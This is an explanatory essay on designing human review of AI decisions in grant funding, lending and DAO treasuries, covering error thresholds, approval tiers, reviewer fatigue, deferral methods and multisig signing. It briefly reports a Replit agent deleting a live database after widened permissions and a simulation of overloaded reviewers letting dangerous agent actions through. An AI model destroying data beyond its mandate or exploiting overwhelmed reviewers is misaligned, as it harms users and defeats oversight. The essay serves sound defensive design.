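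Software suppliers and grants officers should not settle L between themselves. A council's elected members could set it in public along with the scoring criteria, and a credit union or housing co-operative could put it to its members. Most people would struggle to name a figure for the harm of a wrong refusal, so it may be easier to start from the threshold the organisation already uses and calculate the L it implies. With the costs above, a funder that reviews refusals only when the chance of error exceeds 20% is behaving as if a wrong refusal did about £290 of harm. Members who think that figure is far too low have a reason to demand a lower threshold, even if they can't agree on the right one.

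If people can't agree on the costs of errors, they can set the amount of review directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that sets two limits on how often the classifier may decline to answer. A funder could likewise decide that officers will read the most doubtful quarter of proposed refusals and the most doubtful tenth of proposed grants. Choosing these shares still involves a judgement about costs, but members may find it easier to debate shares of applications than to put the harm from errors in pounds.

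### Turning the threshold into tiers

Working out five quantities for every email would be impractical, so organisations can sort actions into a few tiers in advance and calculate thresholds only when it is unclear whether an action needs approval.

| Tier | If nobody acts | When it fits | Example from a community fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The output takes effect at once | Errors are rare, or cheap to undo | Asking an applicant for a missing quote |
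| Notify, with time to cancel | The output takes effect when the veto window closes | Someone who sees the notice would spot an error quickly | A scheduled instalment to an existing grant holder |
| Approve first | Nothing takes effect | The chance of error exceeds the threshold, or the loss is hard to undo | A new grant, a doubtful refusal, a change of bank details |
| Never automate | A person does the work without an AI output to approve | Nobody can put a sensible price on the loss, or the action would weaken the other tiers | Expelling a member, raising the software's own payment limit |

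The notification tier takes little of people's time because nobody has to read the notices. For the same reason, it may catch almost no errors. A notice sent to ten committee members provides very little protection if each assumes that another will read it. Notification suits errors that at least one recipient would recognise and have a motive to stop.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which proposes controls for AI agents in companies, requires human approval before an agent permanently blocks a bank account or approves a high-value transaction. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold. This default is safe for a payment, but it leaves a tenant waiting for a hardship grant, so a hardship fund also needs a deadline and a second reviewer.

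The organisation also needs a tier for outputs it hasn't anticipated. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that applies rules in a fixed order. It blocks forbidden actions first, then allows those on an approved list, and sends everything else to a person. Because forbidden actions are blocked first, an overly broad approval, such as "all payments under £500", cannot release a payment to a banned recipient. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

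*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft web agent that uses a language model, instead of a written list, to decide which actions need approval. The model's instructions require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as submitting a form or making a purchase, but not for an ordinary web search. If unsure, the model should ask for approval. This approach handles unlisted actions better, but the model's decisions are also AI outputs and can be wrong, so a written list is probably safer for payments.

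Tiers also loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that users tired of approval requests click "always allow", and that these permissions keep widening because nothing narrows them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Investigators traced the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. A treasurer who grants software a higher limit for one busy month should therefore set an end date. None of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined adjusted its approval requests to the risk of each action, so a fund that buys one may have to set up the tiers itself.

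### Where the threshold needs fixed rules beside it

The formula assumes that p is known. Software is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual error rates. For example, about 5% of the outputs it gives a 5% chance of error should turn out to be wrong. Suppose the software reports a 2% chance of error for a group of applications when the true rate is 6%. With a threshold of 3.3%, the officer reviews none of them, although all of them should have been reviewed.

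According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and suggested separate thresholds for different classes of case. Some miscalibration is harmless, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, the rule depends only on which side of a cut-off a case falls. If the software reported 0.1% when the true probability was 1%, the kitchen grant would still be on the correct side of the 3.3% cut-off.

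Many scores, such as a grant tool's ratings from 1 to 5, don't give a probability of error. A funder can estimate one by having officers reread, say, 200 past applications that scored 2, without showing them the score. If they find that the software was wrong about 12, p is roughly 6% for that group. With enough past cases, the funder can skip the probabilities, try several cut-offs on those cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a similar method, which chooses both cut-offs by total cost and has outperformed Chow's rule on real data.

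Past applications are little help in judging how well software handles unusual ones. Software tested on established charities may give a confident score to a month-old group with no accounts, or to the first application written in Welsh. A low stated chance of error is weak evidence in these cases, because nobody has checked the software on such applications. A fixed rule can send every application of an untested type to an officer until the funder has seen enough of them.

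Rare large losses cause a different problem. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster who has changed a supplier's bank details, and the loss is £200,000. With the same reviewer as before, the threshold for review is about 0.033%, so a 0.01% chance of fraud falls below it. But the formula treats that risk like a certain loss of £20, and a small credit union might not survive losing £200,000. The credit union would also need data on tens of thousands of payments to tell whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in 2,000, which is above the threshold. Requiring two people to approve every change of bank details avoids the need to estimate the rate.

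Applicants and fraudsters can also adapt to fixed rules. If officers review every request above £1,000, somebody will split a £4,000 request into four. Applying the limit to each applicant's yearly total catches the simplest form of splitting, and randomly reviewing a few automatically handled requests makes other workarounds riskier.

### MIT Solve's three categories

MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology initiative that supports social-impact projects, has published one of the more detailed accounts of a review band in use. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its Global Challenges received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, or about four minutes each. It also reports that the AI tool halved screening time.

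The saving came from screeners not reading some of the applications. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna report that in an earlier trial, a system based on GPT-4 made reviewers more consistent but did not significantly speed up individual reviews. The AI was most reliable on objective checks, such as whether an application contained the required elements, so they suggested using it for a first screening and having people make harder judgements, such as potential impact.

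MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the tool that Solve built with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington. The tool gave each application a "passing probability" and put it into one of three categories. Pass applications went on to the next stage, Fail applications were rejected, and staff decided the ones marked To Review. Like Chow's rule, this system has two cut-offs and leaves the cases between them to people.

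Staff rejected most of the To Review applications: 73% in health, 72% in learning, 65% in climate and 59% in economic prosperity. The ones they advanced had higher average passing probabilities than the ones they rejected. Only 3% of the To Review group reached the semifinals, and fewer than 1% became finalists or winners.

Solve also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed by itself. People agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed, which only added some reviewing time at the next stage. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that people passed. On a second look, staff decided the tool had been right about one and wrong about the other, although reviewers thought the wrongly failed application would not have reached the semifinals.

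The tool was less reliable at giving reasons than at making decisions. When the tool and the staff both failed an application, staff found at least one of the tool's selected failure reasons incorrect 53% of the time, most often a reason about how well the idea fitted the challenge or used technology. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. Solve decided it was not ready to use the rationales as feedback. That seems right, because an applicant who receives a false reason may spend months fixing something that wasn't a problem, and has little chance of contesting the real reason.

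### Should Solve narrow the band?

Solve says it will consider adjusting the thresholds so that the tool filters out more of the weaker applications automatically. Staff rejected most of the To Review applications, which may support this change, but they advanced between 27% and 41%. If the tool had failed the whole band, staff would have disagreed with it that often. Narrowing the band would affect only its lowest-scoring applications, and Solve reports the rejection rate only for the whole band.

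The audit doesn't fill the gap, because it covered applications the tool classified with high confidence, and moving the cut-off would affect less certain ones. The audit was also small. Solve does not break the 80 applications down into passes and fails, but if 40 were fails, one wrong fail would be an error rate of 2.5%, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. Staff agreement with the tool may not be independent evidence either, if staff could see its verdict. In a field experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* found that screeners with AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission.

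A better argument for narrowing the band is that few of its applications got far, but reviewing all of it still seems worthwhile. An applicant gains little if staff pass an application and reviewers drop it a month later. If the only mistake that counts is losing a future semifinalist, p is 3% across the band and probably lower at the bottom. Four minutes of staff time costs £2 at £30 an hour. Suppose staff catch 60% of such mistakes, and that wrongly advancing 5% of the other applications adds £1 to the average cost of a review. At 3%, a review is then worth its cost if losing a semifinalist costs more than about £165. If p were only 0.5% at the bottom of the band, the threshold there would be about £1,000. For an international competition looking for a handful of exceptional projects, even £1,000 seems a low estimate of the cost of losing one.

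The evidence therefore supports testing a narrower band, but not yet adopting one. Screening time is already down to about 95 hours, and cutting that by a third would save about 32 hours a year. For one more round, Solve could have staff use those hours to read the lowest-scoring third of the band without seeing the tool's probabilities, then count how many of those applications reach the semifinals.

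## How many cases reviewers can handle

The threshold formula treats the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. In practice, the catch rate depends partly on how many cases the reviewer has to review. If a manager lowers the threshold to catch more errors, the reviewer gets more cases and may catch fewer errors as a result.

### Two hundred cases a day

A lender's software makes 200 recommendations a day. Twenty of them each have a 30% chance of being wrong, and the other 180 each have a 2% chance. On an average day, 6 of the doubtful recommendations and 3.6 of the rest are wrong, which makes 9.6 errors.

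The lender has one reviewer, who has five hours a day for this work. If she reads only the 20 doubtful cases, she has 15 minutes for each. At a catch rate of 60%, she stops 3.6 of the 6 errors in those cases. If she reads all 200 cases, which contain 9.6 errors, she has 90 seconds for each. If her catch rate then drops to 15%, she stops only 1.4 errors. Full review stops more errors only if her catch rate stays above 37.5% (3.6 / 9.6).

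False overrides make full review look even worse. About 190 of the 200 recommendations are right, and if the reviewer overturns 1% of those, she adds 1.9 errors, which is more than she prevents.

Selective review works here because the lender knows which cases are doubtful. If the software's error estimates were useless, any 20 cases would contain about one error. Reading 20 carefully would stop 0.6 errors, while skimming all 200 would stop 1.4. With these catch rates, the 20 cases must contain at least a quarter of all the errors for selective review to stop more errors than skimming. In the example they contain 62.5%.

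*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, says that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. At 15 minutes each, 200 cases need 50 hours, but the lender has only five hours of reviewer time. The paper also points out that organisations see only the errors their reviewers detect. The overloaded reviewer would log 1.4 errors a day instead of 3.6, so her manager might conclude that the software had improved.

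### What less time does to scrutiny

The catch rates in the example are invented, but studies of other reviewers suggest that scrutiny falls when time is short. US patent examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. In compound tools, one of the simpler fields, the allowance drops from 19.7 hours at the lowest grade studied to 10.2 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions. When examiners' time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work.

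An examiner who cannot give a reason for refusing a patent must grant it. Many approval screens have a similar default, since accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes an explanation. Some examiners' promotions reduced supervision as well as changing the time allowed, but others changed only the time, so time is the more likely cause.

Judges seem to react the same way. After the attacks of September 2001, a surge of immigration cases increased the caseload of two US federal appeals courts by more than 40%. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that judges in those courts began to overturn lower-court rulings less often in unrelated civil appeals. The drop could reflect both fewer mistaken reversals and more missed errors, so it shows reduced scrutiny but not a lower catch rate. An experiment with 1,053 testers directly measured a fall in the catch rate.

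### Matching cases to reviewers

An organisation that can't add reviewing hours can still choose who reads what. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF for sharing out fraud alerts, developed mainly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It has four steps:

1. One model estimates the probability that an application for a bank account is fraudulent.
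2. A second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that application correctly. It learns from past cases that only one reviewer decided, whereas earlier methods generally needed every reviewer's opinion on every case. A single model covers the whole team, so it can use colleagues' records to fill gaps in a reviewer's own.
3. Both models give more weight to past cases in which a mistake would have cost more. In the main scenarios, turning away an honest applicant costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudster, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 17.5 needless refusals.
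4. A solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, looking for the assignment with the best chance of correct decisions that keeps within each reviewer's limit.

Assigning a batch of alerts all at once helps because the best reviewer's time is limited. Suppose Amira has a 95% chance of judging the first of two alerts correctly and a 90% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one alert. If the first alert goes to Amira because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If they swap, they make 1.8.

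Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a dataset of one million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The reviewers were nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of the application. The analysts and the fraud model each decided roughly a tenth of the alerts. The six scenarios differed in the number of alerts and in the relative weight given to missing fraud and rejecting legitimate applications.

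DeCCaF lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In one of the two main scenarios, with the cost of a missed fraud set at 1, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.6 with an earlier deferral method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 with the model alone. DeCCaF did better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which combined the smaller number of alerts with the lowest cost for needless refusals, it did no better than random assignment.

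A small lender would struggle to reproduce even this modest gain. The second model had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. A loan officer who reviews ten cases a week would need more than five years to make that many. A manager can roughly match cases to reviewers by hand, for instance by giving building projects to the committee member who used to run them. Alves and colleagues warn that a skilled reviewer who gets the hardest cases will appear to perform worse. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare reviewers fairly.

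### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer gets but assumes that the last is as well judged as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their simulated reviewer warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases the reviewer has handled in a session, accuracy during the warm-up is

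a(n) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) × (n / m)²

and after the warm-up it is

a(n) = a₂ + (a₁ − a₂) / (1 + exp(k(n − h)))

Here a₀ is a reviewer's starting accuracy, a₁ is their peak accuracy, and a₂ is the level it falls to as they tire. Accuracy peaks at case m, the decline is half complete at case h, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's sets of values and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% at the fifth case, and falls to 85% around the 38th and about 73% by the 60th.

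The software decides whether to send a case to the person based on the case's features and how many cases the person has already had. That count matters because sending an easy case now can make the person less accurate on a hard one later. Training rewards correct answers while keeping the number of cases sent to the person between two limits, which is the "constrained optimisation" in the paper's title. The training procedure raises the penalty for sending a case when the software sends too many, and uses a second penalty to make it send more when it sends too few. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the AI handles about 40% of the cases.

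On four sets of images, the method beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3 percentage points, averaged over every possible split of work between AI and person. The advantage was larger when the reviewer tired. One of the image sets was tested with fatigue patterns that the software had not trained on. With a reviewer who stayed accurate, the method scored 79.7% against 77.3% for the best alternative. The scores were 76.2% against 71.6% with normal fatigue, and 71.7% against 67.5% with rapid fatigue. When the reviewer stayed accurate, sharing the work brought no gain over leaving it all to the AI or all to the person. All the reviewers were simulated, and every case tired them equally. In practice, a disputed set of accounts would probably tire a reviewer more than a two-page form.

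*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to approval gates for AI agents. The test set has 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of these actions as needing approval or blocking. Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

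| Reviews before reliability falls | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through under full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With less escalation than this, the software itself lets too many dangerous actions through. With more, the exhausted reviewer does.

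Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. The paper says the best setting falls below full escalation as a direct consequence of that assumption. If the simulated reviewer had stayed perfect for 125 reviews, escalating everything would have let no dangerous actions through. The test set also consists largely of hard cases, and two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, whereas a lender's recommendations may be 95% right. These are reasons not to copy the 64% or the 72%. The simulation is useful mainly as a reason for organizations to measure how their own reviewers' performance changes over a session.

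### Does accuracy really fall during a session?

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with a curve measured on people. The curve came from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which the share of cancers that mammogram readers found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The method still beat its competitors. However, a far larger study of mammogram readers found no such fall.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout a run, even when they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. As a run went on, they also read faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.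 The pattern held when two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so it wasn't caused by easier cases coming later.

These experts chose their own pace and breaks, and took a median of 36 seconds per case. The patent examiners had less time for each application, which is a different problem from a long session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise a Norwegian study of mammogram readers that did find a small drop in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases. They also report that airport security staff who screened bags for up to an hour and could stop when they liked found as many simulated threats as staff who worked for 20 minutes.

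The evidence for giving reviewers enough time per case is therefore stronger than for any particular session length. The effect on people who check an AI's recommendations is less clear, because the mammogram readers formed their own judgements. Separate research has examined fatigue in loan officers.

Instead of assuming a curve, software can track each reviewer's accuracy. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) train software on how a reviewer's accuracy changes over time and let it update from recent results. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with software that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the pattern learned in training, but recent results mattered more when the reviewer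 departed from that pattern.

Tracking has drawbacks. Software that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer gets no new results, so it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff, and they want the records used only to assign cases. Volunteers on a committee might also resign if their accuracy were charted every hour.

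### Planning for a volunteer grants committee

Six volunteers each have four hours to read applications before a monthly meeting. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the committee can manage 72 readings, enough for two people to read each of 36 applications. If 60 applications arrive, the committee can assign two readers to each of the 12 with the most doubtful AI scores and one to each of the other 48, which uses all 72 readings.

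Each volunteer then has 12 applications. No study here establishes the right batch size for grant readers, but three batches of four would take 80 minutes each and could be done on separate evenings. The mammography evidence suggests letting volunteers decide when to stop, as long as nobody leaves all 12 for the night before the meeting. The chair should cap the total, because a volunteer who takes on 30 applications to be helpful has only eight minutes for each.

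Rotating reviewers spreads the work and stops the same two people from always judging the same type of project, but a newcomer may not know that a quote for rewiring is far too low. A reasonable compromise is to have someone who knows the subject do one of the two readings and rotate the other.

Two readers can also review the same batch in opposite orders, so that no application comes last for both. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a large trial, proposed this for pairs of mammogram readers, who normally worked through 30 to 50 cases in the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the change had no effect in short sessions. A committee can reverse the order without extra resources, but doing so does not replace giving readers more time.

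### Queue order at a small credit union

A credit union has one loan officer with six hours a week to check AI recommendations. At 20 minutes each, she can check 18. The order of her queue matters most in weeks when it holds more than 18, because she won't reach them all.

One sensible way to rank cases is by the loss that each minute of review is likely to prevent. Suppose an officer catches 60% of errors. A payment with a 10% chance of error and £500 at stake takes five minutes to check, so checking it prevents £6 of loss per minute. A loan with a 20% chance of error and £2,000 at stake takes 30 minutes and prevents £8 per minute, so the loan goes first. Ranking alone would leave some members waiting indefinitely, so each case also needs a deadline for the officer to open it. Emergency loan applications should have a very early deadline, since even a correct decision is of little use after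 an eviction.

The threshold for joining the queue can also change with the officer's workload. When she has spare time, reading one more file costs only her wages. When she is fully booked, it takes time she would have spent reviewing another file. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes sending a social media post to human review only if the harm that review would avoid exceeds the harm from delaying other posts, which the software estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

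A fixed threshold sends reviewers too many cases in a busy week and too few in a quiet one. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the credit union might check recommendations with a 4% chance of error on a quiet Monday but only those above 10% when 15 cases are waiting. The proofs and simulations supporting the rule assume that human reviewers are always right, so a real queue would need a higher threshold. Cases that the law or the credit union's rules reserve for a person must stay in the queue however long it gets.

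### When the queue exceeds capacity

Suppose the software escalates 25 cases a week but the officer can check only 18. The credit union can delay cases, pay for more review or reduce what the AI does.

Delay works for a short peak, such as the weeks before Christmas. If the excess continues, the backlog grows by seven cases a week. After ten weeks, 70 members are waiting, and clearing their cases would take the officer almost four weeks even if nobody else applied. A credit union that relies on delay should therefore set a limit on the backlog in advance and decide what to do if the backlog reaches it.

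Seven more reviews a week take 2 hours 20 minutes, which costs £70 at £30 an hour. That may well be cheaper than the errors, and paying for the extra hours is usually the simplest answer to a steady excess of this size. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that hiring, training and better tools raise capacity, but not as fast as AI can raise the number of outputs. A credit union whose software doubles its recommendations every few months can't keep up by hiring alone.

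Giving the AI fewer tasks helps only if it leaves reviewers with less work. If the credit union stops using AI for business loans, the officer must assess those loans from scratch, which probably takes longer than checking a recommendation. Switching off outputs that nobody needs, such as unrequested proposals to raise members' credit limits, saves far more time. A grants committee can also limit its work by closing a round once it has as many applications as it can read, but it should announce the limit beforehand, because otherwise well-organised charities will fill the places first.

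The worst response is to keep the same number of cases and expect the officer to work faster. At 25 cases in six hours, she would have just over 14 minutes for each instead of 20, and the credit union would still record that a person had approved every one.

### Protecting the cases that nobody reads

Rationing review means that nobody checks some applicants' cases. In the example of 200 cases, the 180 unreviewed low-risk recommendations contain 3.6 of the day's 9.6 errors. "Low-risk" means the software is unlikely to be wrong, not that the applicant has little to lose, so the 180 may include many refusals that the software is confident about. The software may also be miscalibrated for one group, reporting a 2% chance of error for recent immigrants with short credit histories when the true figure is 10%. Because nobody reads their files, the lender would collect no evidence of the mistake.

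Skimming every case, at a catch rate of 15%, would stop only 0.5 of the 3.6 errors a day in these applicants' cases. The doubtful applicants would lose the review that had been stopping 2.7 more errors a day in theirs. But the objection is right that a lender shouldn't spend all its review capacity on the cases its software rates as doubtful.

The lender could reserve two of its 20 daily reviews for cases drawn at random from the 180. This would stop about a third of an error fewer per day. Over 250 working days, it would also provide 500 careful readings of cases that nobody would otherwise see. If 100 of them concerned recent immigrants, the reviewer would find about six errors at the true rate of 10%, compared with about one if the software's 2% were correct. Lykouris and Weng build a similar reserve into their method, which sends some posts to people mainly to learn from them but allows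 only one such post in the queue at a time. (Random audits can also test the reviewers themselves.)

Software can check some of the remaining cases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts written by AI. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one item, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose how many items to look up, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, depending on whether the stated error rate made checking worthwhile. A lender that tells an AI reviewer its cases are low-risk may therefore get no checks, and would do better to require a fixed set of checks on every file. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the first system, so the random human readings are still necessary.

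When an automated check misses a wrong refusal and the case isn't drawn for review, the applicant's remaining protection is an appeal. Appeals also take reviewers' time, so a lender should set aside hours for them before deciding how many other cases its reviewers can take.

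## Holding votes and payments until members agree

At a lender, one officer usually makes the final decision, but in a DAO, a co-operative or a residents' association, a decision may need the agreement of many people, most of whom will never read the file. These groups rely on rules about how long software holds a decision, who can cancel it and how many people must sign before a payment is made.

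### A £4,000 proposal, from draft to payment

Suppose the residents' association asks a DAO to pay for the hall kitchen, and the DAO uses AI wherever it can. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual course of a DAO proposal. A member submits it, others discuss it in public, and a vote has to reach set levels of turnout and support. Software then carries out the decision, in some DAOs after an objection period. The process takes about five weeks in Arbitrum, a large DAO that governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, according to Dune's *arbitrum dao the evolution of decentralized governance*. Arbitrum allows at least seven days for discussion, then holds an informal vote and a binding one.

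The AI first drafts the proposal and its payment instruction. The association can still decide not to submit them, and a sponsor may be able to refuse to back them. According to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, every Arbitrum proposal needs the backing of one of a few large delegates, who vote with tokens that other members assigned to them. A sponsor should compare the text with the instruction, because the text may ask for £4,000 while the instruction sends £40,000. Few members could make that comparison. In Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026), for example, the action that members voted on appears as a call to a function named "sendTxToL1".

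Members then discuss the proposal, often after reading an AI summary. Event Horizon (2024), which runs a shared voting pool, began placing these summaries beside each proposal in October 2024. Members can object or persuade the author to change the request, but a late change can make the summary wrong. hvax.eth (2026), in *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* put a treasury transfer to the pool's voters on 2 April. Two days earlier, its proposers had raised the sum from 5,000 to 6,000 ether. At the price they assumed, a summary written before the change would have understated the transfer by $2.2 million. A DAO can avoid this by finalizing the text before the vote and generating the summary from that version.

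AI delegates vote next, on behalf of the members who set them up. Owners of Event Horizon delegates can see how their delegate is going to vote and step in, but if they don't look, the AI decides. Other members can still vote the proposal down, and in Arbitrum they get a second chance to do so in the binding vote.

If the vote passes, a timelock holds the payment for a fixed period, during which anyone with a veto can cancel the payment. Members without a veto can only alert others, appeal if the rules allow it, or withdraw from the DAO before the decision takes effect.

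This DAO keeps its money in a multisig, an account that pays out only after a set number of key holders have signed. If enough of them refuse, the association gets nothing. Once the money has gone, the DAO can only ask for it back, because no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer.

### What happens if nobody acts

Whether a payment can be reversed affects how much approval it needs, but groups also have to decide what their controls do when members are busy or asleep.

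| Control | If nobody acts | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before execution | The output stays on hold | Urgent payments stall, and approvers start clicking to clear the backlog |
| Veto window | The output takes effect at the deadline | Everyone assumes that someone else is checking |
| Spending cap | Payments within the cap go out, and larger ones stop | Small wrong payments add up unnoticed |
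| Multiple signatures | The money stays where it is | Signers copy one another, or too few are available |

A veto window is much less effective when members don't open the notices. Suppose any of five committee members can cancel a payment, and each misses 20% of the bad payments they check. If all five check every payment independently, about 0.03% of bad payments get past them. But if each member opens only 30% of the notices, each stops only 24% of bad payments, and about 25% get past all five. The records would look the same whether or not the members had checked the payment.

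The veto window also has to be counted from the close of the poll, because otherwise a surge of votes in the last five minutes could leave veto holders only five minutes to react. After somebody used fake accounts to influence its pool, Event Horizon said it would extend the window to 22 hours after each poll closed and warn veto holders about late surges and narrow results. Twenty-two hours may be enough for people who expect to be called on, but a volunteer committee might need a week.

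A spending cap limits the loss from an error even if nobody notices it in time. If an AI can pay out £200 a day and the treasurer reads the bank statement every Friday, it can lose at most £1,400 between readings, or £6,000 if she reads it every 30 days. As with split grant requests, the cap has to apply to the total, not to each payment.

A group must also decide whether AI or ordinary software runs these controls. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider imagines a bot that runs an online community according to a constitution its members write in plain language. Fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote, could override the bot. He used to argue that the underlying layer should be software that always gives the same output for the same input, but he has reluctantly come to take the bot seriously because members could write its rules without a programmer.

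This trade-off seems reasonable for moderating a discussion forum, but it is a poor one for a treasury, because a bot that both releases money and judges whether an override vote has passed could get both wrong at once. A cap, a delay and a count of signatures are simple enough for ordinary code to handle. Schneider himself suspects that AI in governance mostly shifts effort from running the community to managing the bots.

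### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five people hold keys to the DAO's account and any three can release a payment. Each independently misses a bad payment, and so signs it, 20% of the time. The chance that at least three sign is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five people sign. About 5.8% of bad payments therefore go out, compared with 20% under a single signer.

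Requiring more signatures stops more bad payments but also delays good ones. The last column below assumes each signer is available and willing to sign a good payment 90% of the time.

| Signatures needed out of five | Bad payments that go out | Good payments that go out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.3% | more than 99.9% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

Requiring any two of five signatures is worse at stopping bad payments than requiring one designated signer's, because whoever wants the payment can keep asking until two of the five agree. A group can prevent this by making a refusal visible to the other signers, or by letting it cancel the request. If the payment goes to three signers and any refusal cancels it, only 0.8% of bad payments go out, but so do only 73% of good ones, again assuming that each signer approves 90% of good payments.

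All these figures depend on the signers making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same AI summary, and it hides the problem in 20% of bad payments, they all sign together or all refuse together. The failure rate then approaches 20%, as if the account had one signer. (How a summary affects one person's judgement is a separate question.)

Having some careful signers may not help. Suppose three of the five rely on the summary and the other two read the invoice. When the summary is misleading, the first three supply all the signatures the payment needs, so the failure rate is still 20%. If only two rely on the summary and three read the invoice, the rate falls to about 10.4%. The number of people who rely on any one source should therefore be smaller than the number of signatures required.

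Signers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same screen. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had approved the payment, but their screen showed a false description of what they were signing. More signers using the same screen would probably have approved it as well. The display that signers check must be independent of whoever proposes the payment. For the hall kitchen, at least one signer could check the amount and recipient against the text that members approved, using a separate device and software from another supplier.

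### DAO-AI and the votes it matched

Members need to know how well an AI votes if it is going to advise them or vote for them. Capponi and colleagues tested this on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Aave and Uniswap. Their system, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, collected each proposal's text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes over time, market data and similar past proposals. The model had to choose the option that would best serve the organisation's long-term growth and give its reasons.

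The AI's choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. On another measure in the paper, which weights votes by tokens, the AI scored 91.2% and people scored 90.8%.

The system more likely succeeded because most of the votes were easy to predict than because it could see how the vote was going. When it had to decide at the start, without the discussion or the tallies, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. On average, 94% of voting power backed the winning option. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had at most 60%, the system matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. The paper gives no comparable human figure for those votes. Some of the results may also have been in the model's training data, since DAOs vote in public.

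In contested votes, an average of 66.8% of voters had made the same choice as the AI, but they held only 45.3% of the voting power. A DAO worried about domination by a few large holders might welcome this, so a low match with official outcomes is not necessarily a fault.

An AI's agreement with members' past votes doesn't show that those votes were good. Suppose members approved 100 grants and ten went to projects that never happened. An AI that agreed with every decision would score 100% on agreement but catch none of the ten failures. An AI that rejected only those ten would score 90%, even though it would be much more useful.

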